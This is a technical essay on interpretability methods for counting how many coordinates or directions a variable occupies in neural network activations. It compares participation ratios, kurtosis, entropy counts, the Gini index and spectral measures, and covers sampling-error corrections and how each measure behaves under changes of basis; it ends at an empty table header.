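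The interpretation of a score depends on the baseline. *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* analyses patterns of stocks that move together, each of which is a vector with one entry for each of 1,000 stocks. In a control with random data, the inverse participation ratio averaged 0.003, which gives an effective number of about 333 stocks. The strongest real pattern, in which nearly the whole market moves in the same direction, had an effective number of about 600. This is well above the random value, so the pattern is unusually even, and the score doesn't mean that 400 stocks were left out. Most of the other strong patterns had inverse ratios four to five times the random value, or effective numbers of roughly 70 to 80 stocks, and many of them matched industries such as banking or car manufacturing.

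A direction can have a participation ratio of *d*/3 without being random. One spread evenly over 256 of the 768 coordinates, with zeros elsewhere, also has a participation ratio of 256 and a kurtosis of 3. Sparse probes could tell the two apart in the running example. A probe on ten coordinates would reach 65% accuracy for this direction and 74% for a random one. A probe on 256 coordinates would match the dense probe's 97.7% for this direction and reach about 96.5% for the random one. Elhage and colleagues similarly warn that whole activation vectors could have a kurtosis of 3 in a privileged basis if the features themselves had Gaussian activations.

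### Scores for the four encodings

The participation ratio and kurtosis depend only on the unit vector *u* of each encoding. The table also gives two alternatives, an entropy count and the Gini index.

| Encoding | Participation ratio | Kurtosis about zero | Entropy count | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one coordinate | 1 | 768 | 1 | 0.999 |
| B: even spread | 768 | 1 | 768 | 0 |
| C: random direction | about 256 | 3 | about 370 | 0.41 |
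| D: half and half | about 4 | about 193 | about 38 | 0.44 |

D has a participation ratio of 4 because coordinate 1 has half of the squared length, not because four coordinates carry the variable. The square of one half is a quarter, and the other 767 entries are so small that their fourth powers add almost nothing, so the ratio is just under 1 divided by a quarter. Spreading the second half of the squared length over a million coordinates instead of 767 would still give 4. A direction spread evenly over four coordinates gets the same score, but sparse probes perform differently on it. A probe on the best single coordinate has 92.1% accuracy for D and 84.1% for the even direction, while a probe on the best four has about 92.5% for D and 97.7% for the even direction.

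The entropy count starts from each coordinate's share of the squared length, $p_i = v_i^2 / \sum_j v_j^2$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$N_{\text{entropy}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Like the participation ratio, the entropy count gives *m* for *m* equal entries. The two disagree about D because they average the reciprocals of the shares differently. The reciprocal of a coordinate's share is the number of coordinates there would be if all had that share, so a share of 1/2 gives 2 and a share of 1/700 gives 700. Both measures weight each reciprocal by the coordinate's share, but the entropy count takes the geometric mean and the participation ratio takes the harmonic mean.

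In D, half of the weight is on coordinate 1, which implies a count of 2. The other half is on the small coordinates, which imply a count of about 740 on a geometric average and 513 on a harmonic one. The geometric mean of 2 and 740 is 38. The harmonic mean of 2 and 513 is just under 4, because a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also notes that, among the versions computed from eigenvalues, entropy is more sensitive to the tail.

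A low participation ratio shows that a few coordinates dominate D, and a much higher entropy count shows that D also has a long tail of small ones, so neither figure is the correct number of coordinates. Reporting both takes no extra effort and would distinguish D from a direction spread evenly over four coordinates, for which both counts are 4. It would also distinguish the random direction, which has an entropy count of 370, from the even one on 256 coordinates, which has an entropy count of 256.

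### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth, and it works equally well for the absolute values of a vector's entries. With those values sorted from smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to largest, $c_{(d)}$, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{d - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{d}\right).$$

The Gini index is 0 when all entries are equal in size and 1 − 1/*d* when only one is nonzero. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested 15 measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. The inverse participation ratio, which they call kurtosis, failed three of the criteria.

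Two of those failures matter little here. One criterion requires the score to stay the same when a vector is joined to a copy of itself, and another requires it to rise when a zero is added. The participation ratio instead doubles in the first case and stays the same in the second, as a count of coordinates should. Multiplying the inverse of the participation ratio by *d* gives the kurtosis computed about zero, which meets both criteria.

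The third failure is that the inverse participation ratio can rise when some absolute value moves from a larger coordinate to a smaller one, although such a transfer should always reduce inequality. For example, changing (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) raises the ratio slightly. However, this transfer also reduces the total squared length. Transferring squared length instead, which is more natural for a variable direction, always lowers the ratio.

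The Gini index of absolute values barely separates D (0.44) from C (0.41), although one coordinate holds half of D's squared length. That coordinate accounts for only 4% of the sum of D's absolute values, so the other 767 largely determine the index. Using squared entries separates the two more clearly, with 0.82 for D and 0.64 for C. A paper that reports a Gini index therefore needs to specify whether it used absolute or squared entries. The index is useful for comparing layers of different widths, but it can't be read as a number of coordinates.

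### Mean differences or probe weights

All of these measures take a vector as input. The difference between the class means and the weights of a dense probe are two obvious choices. In the running example, they point in the same direction because the noise is independent and equally strong on every coordinate. In general, if both classes have noise covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\delta$, the best linear probe has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

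When noise is correlated, the mean difference and the probe's weights can emphasise different coordinates. In the earlier example with P, Q and R, the mean difference is (1.5, 1, 0) and the probe's weights are proportional to (1.5, 5.3, −4.7). Their participation ratios are similar, at 1.7 and 2.2, but the mean difference lies on P and Q, while the probe's weights lie mostly on Q and on R, which the probe uses to cancel noise.

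Differences of scale can have a much larger effect. Suppose we multiply the shift and noise of one coordinate in encoding B by ten. Every set of coordinates is as informative as before, but the participation ratio of the mean difference drops from 768 to 70. The corresponding probe weight shrinks to a tenth, which leaves the participation ratio of the weights at about 767. Real models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B have coordinates with extreme scales, so a low participation ratio for a raw mean difference may reflect one coordinate's scale more than the variable's encoding.

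Dividing each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation before computing the mean difference removes this problem. Each entry then measures how far its coordinate shifts relative to that coordinate's noise, which also determines how well the coordinate predicts the variable by itself. The raw difference is still the right vector for purposes such as describing how much an intervention along it would change each coordinate.

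Probe weights also have the disadvantage of depending on the penalty used in training. If 100 coordinates are exact copies of one another, a penalty on squared weights spreads the weight evenly over them, for a participation ratio of 100. An L1 penalty is the same size whether the weight is shared among the copies or placed on one, so training may put it all on one, for a ratio of 1. The mean difference doesn't depend on a penalty and gives 100. It also has an advantage over the accuracy-versus-*k* curve, which doesn't register exact copies. The standardised mean difference is therefore usually better for measuring how widely a network encodes a variable, and probe weights are better for describing how a particular probe reads it.

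### Sampling error makes every direction look random

The scores for A to D assume that the class means are known exactly. If they are instead estimated from 100 examples per class, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the difference on each coordinate has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14. The squared errors average 0.02 per coordinate and add up to 15.4 over 768 coordinates, almost as much as the true squared shift of 16. For encoding A, the estimated direction has about half its squared length on coordinate 1 and half spread over the rest, and its participation ratio rises from 1 to 3.8.

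This is practically encoding D. The entropy count rises from 1 to about 36, compared with 38 for the true D. A researcher with 100 examples per class could easily report a dominant coordinate with a long tail when there is no tail. Approximate participation ratios for other sample sizes follow.

| Examples per class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 768 | 256 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 575 | 256 | 4.8 |
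| 100 | 3.8 | 310 | 256 | 15 |
| 8 | about 100 | 258 | 256 | about 190 |

Sampling error moves every estimate towards the value for a random direction, so concentrated directions look more spread out than they are and B looks less spread out. With eight examples per class, B and C are indistinguishable. The estimated kurtosis of A falls from 768 to about 200 with 100 examples, and to about 8 with eight examples.

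One can gauge the size of the problem by estimating the direction twice, from separate examples, and taking the cosine between the two estimates. If the cosine is *c*, sampling error has inflated the squared length by a factor of about 1/*c*, and the participation ratio of a highly concentrated direction by up to about 1/*c*². Scherbakov and colleagues measured cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for their concept vectors with 128 stories per side, so sampling error could inflate the ratio by up to about 20%. At the earlier cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 for eight stories, it could inflate the ratio by a factor of 4.5 to 6.6, and at the 0.994 or more for halves of the full set, by only about 1%.

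Splitting the sample can also correct the bias. The bias arises because squaring an estimate squares its error, and a squared error is never negative. If two estimates come from separate examples, their errors are independent and the product of the errors averages zero. The fourth powers need four separate estimates. One divides the examples of each class into four parts, computes a mean difference $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(4)}$ from each part, and uses

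$$\widehat{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^{(1)} v_i^{(2)}\right)\left(\sum_i v_i^{(3)} v_i^{(4)}\right)}{\sum_i v_i^{(1)} v_i^{(2)} v_i^{(3)} v_i^{(4)}}.$$

The numerator and the denominator are then each correct on average, but their ratio can still have a small bias. For A with 100 examples per class, the corrected value is typically within about 0.2 of 1, compared with 3.8 without the correction. Averaging the numerator and the denominator over many random splits before taking the ratio makes the result steadier.

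The correction works less well for widely spread directions. For B, the true value of the denominator is only 0.33, and with 100 examples per class its standard error from a single division of the data is about 0.28, so the corrected ratio could take almost any value, even a negative one. With 1,000 examples per class, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the correction becomes useful. When there are too few examples for the correction, the cosine still shows that the uncorrected score isn't trustworthy.

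### Kurtosis across coordinates and across inputs

Researchers also compute the kurtosis of a single coordinate across many inputs, which measures something different. In a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate, this is the kurtosis of a column. A high value means that the coordinate is usually close to its average and occasionally far from it, as with a neuron that responds to one rare phrase. Kurtosis across the coordinates of one vector is instead computed over a row, or over a direction with as many entries as a row.

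The kurtosis of a row can be higher or lower than that of a column. Suppose one coordinate is always near 50, with Gaussian fluctuations, while the other 767 are Gaussian around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each row then has a kurtosis about zero of roughly 450, but every column has an ordinary kurtosis of 3. If instead all the coordinates equal 1 on the same 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the kurtosis about zero is 100 for each column and 1 for every row that isn't all zeros.

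In encoding A, either would be a poor substitute for the kurtosis of the variable direction, which is 768. Across inputs, coordinate 1 clusters around two equally common averages that lie 4 apart, with noise around each. This two-peaked distribution has a kurtosis of 1.7, lower than a Gaussian's, so a search for heavy-tailed coordinates would miss the only one that carries the variable.

The kurtosis of A's individual activation vectors is no more helpful. If the two class averages are 2 and −2 on coordinate 1 and zero elsewhere, that coordinate contributes an average of only 5 to a total squared length of about 772. The rest is Gaussian noise, so the kurtosis across each vector's coordinates averages about 3.0, the same as for a random direction. Averaging the activations within each class before taking the difference removes the noise and exposes the concentration.

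## How many directions does a variable occupy in any basis?

The coordinate participation ratio changes when the axes rotate. It also takes a single vector as input, so it can't describe a variable whose values differ along several directions. Counting those directions requires a covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues are the variances along its principal directions, and they don't change when the axes rotate.

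### Two soft counts of eigenvalues

The spectral participation ratio uses the same formula as before, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ in place of squared entries:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

With *D* equal eigenvalues, the ratio is again *D*, but if the eigenvalues are unequal, the directions it counts don't contain all the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* cites a finding that, for example, when the ratio is 10, the ten largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80% of the variance.

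Roy and Vetterli proposed the effective rank (erank) in *The Effective Rank* (2007). It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total, which is the entropy count from the last section with eigenvalues in place of squared entries. Their example is a pair of Gaussian variables that are highly but not perfectly correlated. The covariance matrix has rank 2, but nearly all the variance lies along one direction, so the effective rank is only slightly above 1. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank of the same eigenvalues.

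### Whole activations and class means

The result depends far more on the choice of covariance matrix than on the choice of formula. Suppose a variable takes value $v$ with frequency $\pi_v$, and activations with that value have mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$. The covariance of all the activations then splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_v \pi_v \Sigma_v}_{\text{within classes}} + \underbrace{\sum_v \pi_v (\mu_v - \bar\mu)(\mu_v - \bar\mu)^{\top}}_{\text{between classes}},$$

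where $\bar\mu$ is the overall mean. Only the between-class part describes how the average activation moves when the variable changes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* makes the same split for embeddings of text, with the identity of the language model that wrote each text as the variable.

In encodings A to D, the within-class covariance has 768 eigenvalues of 1, and the between-class covariance has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 4. The total covariance therefore has one eigenvalue of 5 and 767 of 1, which gives a participation ratio of 772² / (25 + 767), or about 752, and an effective rank of 764. Without the variable, both would be 768. Encoding the variable strongly lowers both measures slightly, but we cannot tell from the participation ratio that the variable has only one direction.

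The count of directions for a whole activation can also be lower than the count for a variable inside it. Rudman and colleagues found that the largest outlier coordinate in GPT-2 had a variance of about 3,500. If the other 767 coordinates each had a variance of 1, the participation ratio of the whole activation would be 1.5, but the weekdays could occupy six directions among those coordinates.

### At most *m* − 1 directions for *m* values

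A variable with *m* values can't have more than *m* − 1 directions by this method. Write $d_v = \mu_v - \bar\mu$ for the deviation of each class mean from the overall mean. Since $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average of the class means, the weighted deviations cancel:

$$\sum_{v=1}^{m} \pi_v d_v = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_m = -\frac{1}{\pi_m}\sum_{v=1}^{m-1} \pi_v d_v.$$

The last deviation is a combination of the others, so all *m* of them span at most *m* − 1 dimensions. Multiplying the between-class covariance by any vector orthogonal to every deviation gives zero. The matrix therefore has at most *m* − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and neither soft count can exceed their number.

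When a variable has two values, the between-class covariance is $\pi_0 \pi_1 \delta\delta^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue for any nonzero $\delta$, so the score is always 1.

| Encoding | Participation ratio of the variable direction | Spectral ratio, class means | Spectral ratio, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one coordinate | 1 | 1 | 752 |
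| B: even spread | 768 | 1 | 752 |
| C: random direction | about 256 | 1 | 752 |
| D: half and half | about 4 | 1 | 752 |

The spectral measures of the class means aren't worth computing for a two-valued variable. They can't distinguish A from B. They also don't show whether the network encodes the variable, because two averages from a finite sample always differ a little, so the measures equal 1 even when the network doesn't encode it.

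The bound requires subtracting the overall mean. Otherwise, a two-valued variable could score anything up to 2, because its two raw averages usually point in different directions from the origin.

### Seven weekdays

For a variable with seven values, such as the day of the week, the score can range from 1 to 6. If the average activations for the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius *r*, the variance is *r*²/2 along each of the two axes of the circle's plane and zero in every direction perpendicular to the plane, so both counts are exactly 2. The weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B resembles this arrangement. If instead every pair of days is the same distance apart, as in a one-hot code, the covariance matrix has six equal nonzero eigenvalues and both counts are 6.

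The score also depends on how often each day occurs. Suppose the seven averages are equidistant, but 94% of the examples are Mondays and each other day has 1%. The between-class covariance then has one eigenvalue about 6.6 times as large as each of the other five, for the direction that separates Monday from the rest. The participation ratio falls from 6 to 2.8, even though the averages haven't moved. Giving every value equal weight avoids this, and is better for studying how the network arranges the values rather than how much of a dataset's variance they explain.

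Neither count depends on how far apart the averages are. Moving the averages for all seven days a hundred times closer together leaves the score at 6. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* gives another example, in which fifteen language models each wrote 50 metaphors for each of twelve topics. "Time" was the least varied topic by the total variance of each model's responses, since most responses compared time to a river. It was the most varied by participation ratio, because the small remaining differences pointed in many directions. A count of a variable's directions therefore needs to be reported with the total between-class variance or a probe's accuracy.

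### One spectrum, several answers

When the eigenvalues are unequal, the count depends on the formula. For example, a variable with four values whose between-class covariance has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of 10² / (64 + 1 + 1), or 1.52. The eigenvalues' shares of their sum are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.64, so the effective rank is about 1.9.

Effective rank can also be 2.6 here, depending on which matrix one uses. Roy and Vetterli define it for any matrix through its singular values. For a covariance matrix, these are the eigenvalues. The definition applies equally well to the table of class means, with one row per value and the overall mean subtracted. The singular values of that table are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, here 2.83, 1 and 1. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal (0.59, 0.21 and 0.21) and so raises the effective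 rank. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) points out that one may use squared singular values instead, which brings the figure back to 1.9.

| Count | From eigenvalues (8, 1, 1) | From singular values (2.83, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Number that are not zero | 3 | 3 |
| Effective rank | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Participation ratio | 1.52 | 2.33 |
| Total divided by the largest | 1.25 | 1.71 |

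*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes a family that includes all four rows of the table. The family's parameter sets how much small values count, from fully in the top row to hardly at all in the bottom row.

Roy and Vetterli's argument for the entropy formula favours using the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, at least when the question is about variance, because the entropy in their derivation is computed from variances. They take many independent random vectors and expand the products of their components into terms. With three directions and *R* vectors there are 3<sup>*R*</sup> terms, but most have so little variance that an approximation can omit them. As *R* grows, the number of terms worth keeping approaches erank<sup>*R*</sup>, so the effective rank is the average number of significant directions per vector.

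Many papers instead count the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance. Here that count is 3, because the first two components account for only 90%. If the eigenvalues changed slightly, to 8, 1.6 and 0.4, the count would drop to 2. The two soft counts would change much less, to about 1.5 and 1.8.

### Directions that separate the values well

An eigenvalue of the between-class covariance measures how far the averages spread along a direction, but how well that direction separates the values also depends on the noise along it. Suppose the noise in the last example has a variance of 8 along the direction with eigenvalue 8, and 1 along the other two. Dividing each eigenvalue by the noise variance along its direction gives 1, 1 and 1, and the count rises from 1.5 to 3. The three directions are equally useful to a probe.

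Reduced-rank regression estimates the count by limiting how many directions the probe can use. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) explains the method for neuroscientists, who use it to find how many activity patterns in one brain region help predict activity in another. The method fits an ordinary least-squares prediction, computes the principal components of the predicted outputs, and keeps only the top *r*. Truncating the regression weights directly would give a different answer, because it ignores how much each input direction varies.

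To apply this to a variable with *m* values, one can use the activations as inputs and give each value its own output, equal to 1 when the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. The number of directions a linear probe needs is the smallest *r* whose held-out predictions are about as good as the full regression's. This number also can't exceed *m* − 1, because the *m* outputs always add up to 1. For weekdays on a circle, the exact regression has rank 2, as does the between-class covariance.

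### Sampling error in both directions

With too few inputs, the participation ratio of a whole activation comes out too low. Its denominator is proportional to the average squared inner product between pairs of centred activation vectors. If the activations fill many directions, two different inputs usually have a small inner product. But the average also includes each input paired with itself, whose inner product is the vector's full squared length. With *P* inputs, 1/*P* of the pairs are of this kind. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives the approximate effect:

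$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q}.$$

The last term matters when the *Q* recorded coordinates are a sample from a larger population, such as the neurons that an electrode array reaches. For example, if the true value is 50 and there are 200 inputs and 100 recorded neurons, the formula predicts an estimate of about 29. The formula assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and that all the quantities are large.

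The paper's corrected estimator leaves out the pairs that cause the bias. Its numerator and denominator are averages over only those products of activations in which all the inputs are different and all the coordinates are different. Both averages are then unbiased, though their ratio still has a small bias. On synthetic data with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

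In an artificial network one can record every coordinate, so only the sampling of inputs needs correcting for. A test on a Llama 3 model supported this. It used activations from the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages, with 4,096 coordinates per activation. Correcting for the sampling of inputs alone worked as well as the full correction, while correcting for coordinates alone was no better than no correction. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimate was much too low in every layer. Because 48 centred vectors can span at most 47 dimensions, the estimate had to be too low if the true value was above 47. It still roughly preserved the shape of the profile across layers.

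The between-class covariance has the opposite problem. The seven weekdays are the full set, so pairing a day with itself is correct. The error comes from noise in the averages, which shifts each one in its own random direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, these seven shifts are almost at right angles to one another, and they make any arrangement look like seven equidistant points. The following values are for 768 coordinates with independent unit noise and weekdays on a circle of radius 2.

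| Examples per day | Estimated participation ratio (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.04 |

With 100 examples per day, a researcher could easily mistake a circle for a nearly one-hot code. A network that doesn't encode the weekday at all would also score about 5.9, at any sample size, because the estimated averages would be entirely noise.

Splitting the sample fixes this, as it did for a single direction. Divide the examples of each value into four parts, and let $M_1, \dots, M_4$ be the tables of centred class means from the four parts, with one row per value. Then

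$$\widehat{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M_1 M_2^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(M_3 M_4^{\top})}{\operatorname{tr}(M_1 M_2^{\top} M_3 M_4^{\top})},$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With 100 examples per day, the result for the circle is typically within about 0.2 of 2, against 4.6 without the correction. The paper's own correction for noise works similarly, with two separate recordings of every input. If the network doesn't encode the variable, the numerator and denominator both average zero and the ratio is meaningless, so it makes sense to run a probe first.

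### Five hidden factors in eleven dimensions

The clearest test of a predicted number of directions comes from *Transformers learn factored representations*, the study mentioned earlier in which 11 dimensions held 95% of the residual stream's variance. Each of the five hidden factors is a process with a three-dimensional state, and to predict the next token, a model has to track its beliefs about each process. For a process with three hidden states, these beliefs are three probabilities that add up to 1, so they vary in only two dimensions, for the same reason that *m* class means span *m* − 1 dimensions.

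A model could track the five processes separately, in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or it could track every combination of their states, in 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Some of the 242 dimensions have very little variance, so the joint representation would reach 95% of the variance with 135. The measured 11 should therefore be compared with 135 rather than 242, but it is still far closer to 10.

The models in the main experiment had only 120 residual-stream coordinates, too few for the full joint representation, which needs 135 dimensions. Larger models with up to 480 coordinates gave similar counts, which makes the result much stronger. Before training, the activations of the 120-coordinate model needed about 100 dimensions to reach 95%, so the low count is a result of training.

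To count the dimensions each process uses, the experimenters varied one of the five processes at a time, held the other four fixed, and computed the principal components of the resulting activations. The five counts added up to 14, while the five sets of activations together needed 12 dimensions, so the processes shared few directions. Training markedly reduced the overlap between processes in their first two components but not in the later ones, which suggests that each process has about two dimensions of its own.

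The token embeddings match the *m* − 1 bound almost exactly. Each of the 432 ordinary tokens stood for a combination of five hidden symbols, three with three possible values and two with four. Separate codes for the five symbols would need at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. The trained embedding matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values, even though the model received only arbitrary token numbers.

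The number of directions can also change during training. In another experiment, a random token replaced the true one with some fixed probability. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking each process separately loses information. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps, and only later expanded into more.

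### Swapping the directions for digits and names

Variance shows where activations differ, but the model may not use those differences. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tested a set of directions by changing the activations along them. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 512 residual-stream coordinates on short programs. Each program has 16 lines such as "a=3" or "b=a", and a last line that names the variable whose value the model must give. Finding the answer can take up to four steps, and the trained model was right more than 99.9% of the time.

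To find the relevant directions, they reduced the activations at the right-hand side of each assignment to 256 principal components. They then trained two linear classifiers with an L1 penalty, one to predict the digit and the other to predict the variable's name. The digit classifier kept 10 components, and the name classifier kept 26.

They then ran the model on one program while replacing only the selected components of its activations with those from a different program. Swapping the 10 digit components had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the 26 name components did in 87.08%. The selected components therefore carry information that the model uses, usually enough to change the outcome.

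The differences between class means span at most 9 dimensions for ten digits and at most 25 for 26 letters. The 10 and 26 principal components selected for digits and names therefore exceed the number of directions each variable can occupy by at least one. A variable can need more components than it has directions because the principal components of the whole activation needn't line up with the differences between class means. Even a variable with a single direction could need many components if that direction lies at an angle to all of them. In effect, Wu and colleagues ran a sparse probe with principal components as the coordinates. The between-class covariance would give the number of directions, and swapping only those directions would show whether 9 and 25, or fewer, are enough.

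### The rank needed to restore a model's loss

One can also count directions by their effect on the model's predictions. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) does this for a 12-layer transformer with 768 residual-stream coordinates. Some of its units compute an approximate logical AND of two detectors. Switching off any one of these units barely changed the loss, but switching off all of them, in every layer, raised it by 0.65 nats, which nearly doubles perplexity (the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between).

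For each layer, Oskin removed the combined output of the AND units, then added back an approximation limited to *r* directions. Restoring 95% of the lost performance took 4 directions in the first layer and about 256 in the tenth and eleventh. The early units were near-copies of a few operations, with around 180 units for each operation.

A participation ratio would not have shown the increase. In every layer, a single direction held 74 to 90% of the variance of the units' activity, which limits the participation ratio to at most 1/0.74², or about 1.8. In the eleventh layer, restoring one direction recovered only 3.7% of the loss. The directions with the most variance were nearly irrelevant to the predictions there.

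The same fact makes the figure of 256 hard to interpret. If the approximation adds directions in order of their variance, as these results suggest, it must include all the high-variance directions before any low-variance one. If the loss depended on only five directions, ranked between 250th and 256th in variance, the result would still be 256. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how many directions matter, and it comes from a single training run.

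The experiment also counts directions for all the AND units of a layer together, but individual variables in that layer can be much simpler. In the eleventh layer, the best single unit detected newlines with an AUROC of 1.00 and digits with 0.97. The best linear combination of all the units scored 0.97 for newlines and 0.94 for digits. Each of these variables has two values, so there is one direction between its class means, while restoring the loss in this layer takes about 256 directions.

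### Layer-by-layer counts

*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, also by Oskin, reports the participation ratio of the whole residual stream at every layer of a 12-layer model with 768 coordinates. The ratio, averaged over five training runs, dropped to roughly 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. It was also useful for spotting failed runs. Four of nine runs with different random seeds didn't produce a usable model. In one of these four, the ratio was between 1 and 5 in the early layers, and in another it climbed above 130 in the middle.

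The ratio can rise towards the end of the network without variables such as tense or weekday spreading over more directions. Tense has one between-class direction whether a layer's ratio is 10 or 70, and weekdays could form the same circle in both layers. The rise could come from more variables, from a more even division of the variance among the same variables, or from variation unrelated to any variable a researcher has labelled.

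Whole-activation profiles differ between models. In the Llama 3 test, the ratio rose towards the middle layers and then fell, the reverse of the pattern in the smaller model. The two models differ in size and training, and the Llama test used only the last token of each sentence in one language at a time, which removes most of the variation between tokens and all of the variation between languages. Computing the between-class covariance of the same labelled variable at every layer, with equal weights and split samples, would give profiles that are easier to compare.

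## How does each measure change when the basis changes?

A change of basis replaces every activation vector $x$ with $Mx$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. Besides rotations, the simplest cases are permutations, which reorder the coordinates; sign flips, which negate some of them; and rescaling, which multiplies each coordinate by its own nonzero constant. A general invertible map can combine these and also skew the axes.

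| Measure | Permutation and sign flips | Rotation | Rescaling single coordinates | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best *k*-sparse accuracy | Same: the sets only get new names | Changes: each new coordinate mixes old ones | Same: the weights compensate | Changes: coordinates mix |
| Dense-probe accuracy | Same: the weights move with the coordinates | Same: the weights rotate too | Same: the weights compensate | Same: the weights undo the map |
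| Coordinate participation ratio and kurtosis of the raw mean difference | Same: order and sign don't matter | Changes: squared length moves between coordinates | Changes: stretched coordinates gain squared length | Changes: mixing and stretching |
| The same two scores for the standardised mean difference | Same: order and sign don't matter | Changes: coordinates mix | Same: shift and noise scale together | Changes: coordinates mix |
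| Spectral participation ratio and effective rank | Same: this is a special case of an orthonormal change | Same: the eigenvalues stay the same | Changes: stretched directions gain variance | Changes: stretched directions gain variance |
| The same two counts for class means, relative to the noise | Same: signal and noise change together | Same: signal and noise change together | Same: signal and noise change together | Same: signal and noise change together |
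| Number of nonzero eigenvalues of the class means | Same: no direction disappears | Same: no direction disappears | Same: no direction disappears | Same: no direction disappears |

The two probe rows follow from one identity. A probe with weights $w$ computes $w^\top x$, and

$$w^\top x = (M^{-\top} w)^\top (Mx),$$

so the weights $M^{-\top}w$ give the same predictions in the new basis. A dense probe can always use them. A *k*-sparse probe can use them only if they have at most *k* nonzero entries, and the only matrices that guarantee this for every sparse probe are those that just permute and rescale the coordinates.

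These rows assume training without a weight penalty. A penalty on squared weights depends on the length of the weight vector, which changes under rescaling but not rotation. An L1 penalty is sensitive to both. Ranking coordinates by raw mean difference can also break invariance to rescaling, even though the best set of coordinates stays the same. If software subtracts the mean of the entries before computing kurtosis, sign flips can change the result. For example, flipping half the signs in encoding B turns an undefined value into 1.

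Rescaling a coordinate can greatly change a spectral count. In a one-hot code for the weekday, the class means have a spectral participation ratio of 6. Multiplying Monday's coordinate by ten lowers the ratio to 1.1, because nearly all the variance now lies along the direction that separates Monday from the other days. The class means still span six dimensions, and if the noise on that coordinate grew by the same factor, a probe would do exactly as well as before. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ avoid this problem because they measure the spread of the class means relative to the noise.

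### Some basis always makes one coordinate sufficient

Suppose a dense probe predicts a two-valued variable from the sign of $w^\top x + b$. In an orthonormal basis whose first axis points along $w$, the first coordinate is $w^\top x / \lVert w \rVert$, and thresholding it at $-b/\lVert w \rVert$ gives exactly the dense probe's predictions. This works for every two-valued variable that a linear probe can read, however widely the network spreads it over the native coordinates.

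In the earlier example with P, Q and R, the best single coordinate gives 77.3% accuracy and all three together give 91.5%. If the new basis has an axis along the probe's weights, roughly (0.21, 0.73, −0.65), the coordinate on that axis gives 91.5% alone. If the axis lies along the mean difference instead, the mean difference has a participation ratio of 1, but the coordinate gives only 81.6%. For a variable with *m* values, the same construction needs at most *m* − 1 coordinates.

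A search over rotations can even find a coordinate that seems to encode randomly assigned labels. If 200 activation vectors with 768 coordinates are given random binary labels, some hyperplane almost certainly separates the two groups perfectly, because there are fewer points than dimensions. Some rotation therefore has a first coordinate that classifies all 200 correctly, but that coordinate would be right only about half the time on new examples.

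A claim that a variable is concentrated is therefore informative only if the researcher chose the basis without using information about the variable. The native basis meets this condition. So do principal components and sparse autoencoder latents, if they were computed without the variable's labels. Trying several such bases and reporting only the best result weakens the claim, for the same reason that searching over rotations does.

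Even a basis computed without the labels can concentrate some variables more than others. In all four encodings, the activations have a variance of 5 along the variable direction and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With 10,000 examples, the first principal component would have a cosine of about 0.99 with the variable direction, so one coordinate in the principal-component basis would be enough for A, B, C and D. This would depend on how much of the variance the variable accounts for, not on the native axes. If the class averages were 0.4 apart instead of 4, the first component would only begin to line up with the variable at roughly half a million examples.

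### The four encodings before and after a random rotation

A random rotation turns A, B and D into C, and C into another example of C.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Any of the four after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
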